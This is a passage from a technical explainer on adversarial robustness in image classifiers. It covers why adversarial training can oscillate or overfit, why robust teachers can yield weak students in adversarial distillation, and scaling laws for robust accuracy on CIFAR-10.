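Adversarial training can also fail when a robust solution exists and the network could represent it. For example, suppose a classifier and an attacker take turns, and a feature averages $0.03y$, where $y$ is 1 or −1. The attacker can shift the feature by 0.06. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack moves the average to $-0.03y$. If the classifier then retrains fully on the attacked inputs, the best weight is negative. The next attack moves the average to $0.09y$, and the best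 weight becomes positive again. This cycle can repeat forever without reaching the robust answer, a weight of zero. Real adversarial training changes the weights only slightly between attacks, which should reduce these swings.

With too few samples, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy. Suppose each input has one useful feature, equal to 6 or −6 depending on the class, and 10,000 noise features with standard deviation 1. The attacker can only shrink the useful feature from 6 to 3. With 100 training samples, the linear classifier with the widest margin gives the useful feature a weight proportional to its size in training. It also gives the noise features weights by chance, and their combined length is about 10 on the same scale.

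After ordinary training, the useful feature has a weight of 6, so it contributes $6 \times 3 = 18$ to the score of an attacked input. The noise has a standard deviation of about 10, and the classifier is right about 96% of the time. In adversarial training, the useful feature never exceeds 3, so its weight is only 3. It contributes 9, and robust accuracy falls to about 82%. The attack weakens the useful feature during training but leaves the noise as easy to memorize as before. With 1,000 samples, the accidental weights shrink to a combined length of about 3, and both classifiers are right more than 99% of the time. Adversarial training causes the drop in robust accuracy here, but more data would prevent it, so the training and data explanations can overlap.

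### Why robust teachers can fail

Adversarial distillation is meant to pass robustness from one network to another. A student network learns to match a robust teacher's output probabilities, rather than fixed labels, on attacked images. The most robust teachers often don't produce the most robust students.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks, using six methods and ten random starting points. They evaluated each network at the point in training when it was most robust and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong.

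| Network | Images that all 60 networks got wrong | Share of CIFAR-10 training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

The number falls sharply with network size, which is good evidence that small networks lack capacity. But the larger networks may just have memorized more of the training set by the time their test accuracy peaks, rather than learned something general about these images.

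In Lee and Chung's theory, a two-layer student network can detect one robust feature but is built so that it cannot detect another. The student first learns the feature it can detect, and images containing that feature soon stop affecting training. Images with the other feature still produce a large loss, which the student can reduce only by memorizing random noise in them. An attacker can then exploit the memorized noise on new images. Robust test error approaches or exceeds 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two classes, even though the student has correctly learned the feature it can detect.

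A teacher that is confident about those images pushes the student toward the same memorization, while an unsure teacher doesn't. Both teachers may be robust, and the one that harms the student may be better at the task because it can use a feature that the student can't.

Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an unsure one, using five distillation methods on real images. On the difficult images, the average entropy was 0.06 for the confident teacher and 1.88 for the unsure one. An entropy of 2.30 would mean equal probabilities for all ten classes.

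| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Loss of robust accuracy after the peak | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Gap between robust training and test accuracy | 53.2 points | 28.1 points |

These two teachers differ in more than their confidence, but the pattern also held across a wider collection of public models. Teachers with higher entropy on the difficult images produced more robust students, while teachers that were more accurate under AutoAttack tended to produce less robust ones.

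The last two rows show that preventing robust overfitting is not enough to make robustness generalize. The unsure teacher almost eliminated the late decline, but its students were still 28 points less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of data and network size together. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from several generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

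$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the synthetic images differ from real ones. It is zero for a perfect match and 1.65 for their best generator. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and the third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Better images lower the floor and make each additional image slightly more valuable relative to that floor.

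A separate fit gives robust accuracy as $1.2575 - 0.7496L$, where $L$ is the loss. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

The formula works well on a network outside the range used to fit it. For the top CIFAR-10 model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, it predicts a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of 73.7%, or about 73% under AutoAttack. The measured figure is 73.71%. The comparison is not exact, because only 300 million of the synthetic images were distinct and the training set also included real ones.

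One can use the same formula to estimate what limits this model, by removing one restriction after another:

| Change | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Top model as trained | 73.7% |
| Unlimited network size | 78.1% |
| Unlimited synthetic images as well | 83.7% |
| Perfect image quality as well | 89.8% |

Data therefore accounts for more of the predicted gain than network size, about 12 points compared with 4. Experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues support this. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network less than a third as large on more images and reached 71.59%.

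The plateau near 90% is less certain than the fit within the tested range. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. The predictions differ even more for the images available now. At $10^{25}$ operations, several thousand times the computation used for the top model, the paper's three methods predict losses that correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%, with the highest coming from a simple power law with no floor.

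Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with perfect synthetic images, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. By their formula, the best use of this computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images of 32 by 32 pixels.

This figure is at most a rough guide. The curve is almost flat by then, so a small change in the constants could move the figure by many orders of magnitude. With the rounded constants, accuracy at $10^{30}$ operations is 88.7%, and it would never reach the human estimate of 90.46%, which lies slightly above the plateau. The practical conclusion is more reliable: under every version of the formula, large gains from computation alone would require an extremely large amount of it. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 370 times as much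 computation.

Later results broadly agree. Prach and Lampert found that data was the main factor for a very different kind of network, and Wang and colleagues obtained large gains on ImageNet by using a larger network and far more images. Neither result tests the plateau, since that would require CIFAR-10 networks much more robust than the current best.

The training method may also cause part of the error floor. All the runs behind the formula used WideResNets and nearly the same version of adversarial training. If that method consistently settles on a poor solution, the resulting errors would remain however large the network or dataset became, and the fitted floor would include them. It would also include errors caused by invalid adversarial images. These images plausibly explain much of the floor, because the human estimate is close to the predicted plateau, but two similar percentages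 don't show that the same images are responsible. Repeating the scaling study with another architecture and training method would help separate the two causes, because errors caused by the method should change while a limit set by the images should stay about the same.
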